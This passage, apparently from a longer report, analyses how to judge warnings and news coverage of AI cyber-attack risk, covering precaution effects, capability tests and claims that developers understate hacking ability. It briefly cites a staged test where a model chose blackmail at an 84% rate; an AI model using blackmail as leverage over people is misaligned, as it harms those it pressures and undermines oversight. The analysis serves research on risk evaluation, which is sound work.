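Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is true. If it is true and no one takes precautions, there is a 40% chance of a major attack within a year. If it is exaggerated, the chance is 5%. A year without a major attack or any precautions should lower the reader's confidence in the warning from 50% to 39%, because such a year is 60% likely if the warning is true and 95% likely if it is exaggerated. But if companies repair their software, and this cuts the chance of an attack to 5% even if the warning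 is true, a year without an attack is equally likely either way and the reader should stay at 50%.

This also protects bad warnings. A developer that exaggerates can always credit its own precautions when nothing happens, so a warning needs some test that precautions do not spoil. Several are possible:

- Direct tests of the model's ability, like AISI's, give the same answer whether or not anyone has repaired real software.
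- Events after a comparable model becomes widely available show what happens once the original developer's restrictions no longer keep the ability away from attackers.
- Software whose makers had no early access can serve as a comparison. If the warning was right, attacks on it should rise more than attacks on the partners' software once attackers have similar models.
- A developer can state in advance what it expects to happen, by when and under what precautions.

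The public release of GPT-5.5 was a partial version of the second test. Sceptics point out that no catastrophe followed, and the Glasswing organisations' steady count of about 6.5 exploited flaws a month is consistent with that. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation than the version of Mythos Preview the partners had, and OpenAI's safeguards restricted its most dangerous uses. The count covers only flaws disclosed in the first few months after the launch, in software from companies that had early access to Mythos.

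The difference-in-differences estimates would miss any increase in attacks that GPT-5.5 caused equally across all companies, because they subtract one group's change from the other's. Researchers therefore need total numbers of attacks and losses, including at small organisations that are slow to install fixes. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would provide a much better test of the warnings, because no developer could block attackers from using it.

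### The claim that developers understate the danger

Some researchers make the opposite complaint, that developers make their models look less capable of hacking than they are. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) present a system that lets language models plan and carry out tests with hacking tools. It finished first among the AI teams in a contest between humans and AI, and in the top 20 overall. They report that it completed challenges 11 times faster than humans on average. Developers' claims of limited ability do not match such results, they argue, and they see "concerning patterns of capability downplaying".

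Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company behind the system, which benefits if readers believe that the right tools reveal hidden abilities. Their results are evidence that a model can do more with better tools, but not that any developer deliberately chose weak tests. The complaint also dates from April 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both issued some of the strongest warnings in the industry, so it is hard to accuse them of generally playing down cyber abilities that year.

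The technical point is still sound. When AISI compares models over time, it limits how much text a model can process on each task, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. The early Mythos results that the press reported in April also understated what the version partners were using could do.

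A weak test matters most when a developer concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools. To check whether developers' reports understate risk, outside testers would repeat those tests with the best available tools and a larger budget. If the models often crossed the threshold in the repeated tests, even accurate news stories about the reports would be too reassuring.

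Some findings never reach reporters. Sistany notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report a flaw only once attackers are exploiting it. A company that uses AI to find a serious flaw and postpones the fix therefore has no duty under that law to tell anyone yet. Journalists can report little about the thousands of undisclosed flaws that Anthropic's partners found beyond the total Anthropic supplies.

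### Judging the four kinds

Some news stories have clearly exaggerated the severity of risks. Coverage of the blackmail scenario, for example, often presented a model's choice in a staged test as normal behaviour. But independent tests confirmed much of the warning about Mythos Preview, and some sceptical coverage made the model sound less impressive than the evidence suggested. Nobody has compared a representative sample of articles with later tests, so there is no proof that coverage systematically exaggerates severity.

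News coverage may distort readers' sense of how likely these dangers are. The 84% blackmail rate and the three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones apply only once testers have set up the dangerous situation. A headline that leaves out the set-up can lead readers to mistake such a figure for the chance of a real attack, but no experiment has measured how many do. Most of these dangers also lack a reliable real-world rate to compare with readers' estimates.

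In content analyses of coverage up to October 2024, existential risks appeared in far fewer articles than economic or political risks. This is evidence against the common complaint that catastrophic warnings crowd out everyday harms. It does not prove that reporters neglected catastrophic risks, because a balanced share depends on how much weight one gives to a present harm compared with a larger one that may never happen. Coverage could have changed a great deal since Mythos, but nobody has measured it, so it is not known whether catastrophic risks received too much or too little attention in 2026. Nor has anyone systematically listed the system card findings that received no coverage, which would be the most direct way to learn what readers are missing.

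The evidence on timing suggests that experts expected dangerous abilities to arrive later than they did. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Stories that repeated the experts' forecasts would have made these abilities seem further away than they were. Dangerous abilities can arrive long before anyone uses them to cause a disaster, so this evidence doesn't show whether experts were wrong about the timing of harm. Dario Amodei's September forecast about AI agents taking over the internet will be testable between March and September 2027. If developers slow down as he asked, though, the precaution problem will apply to his forecast too.
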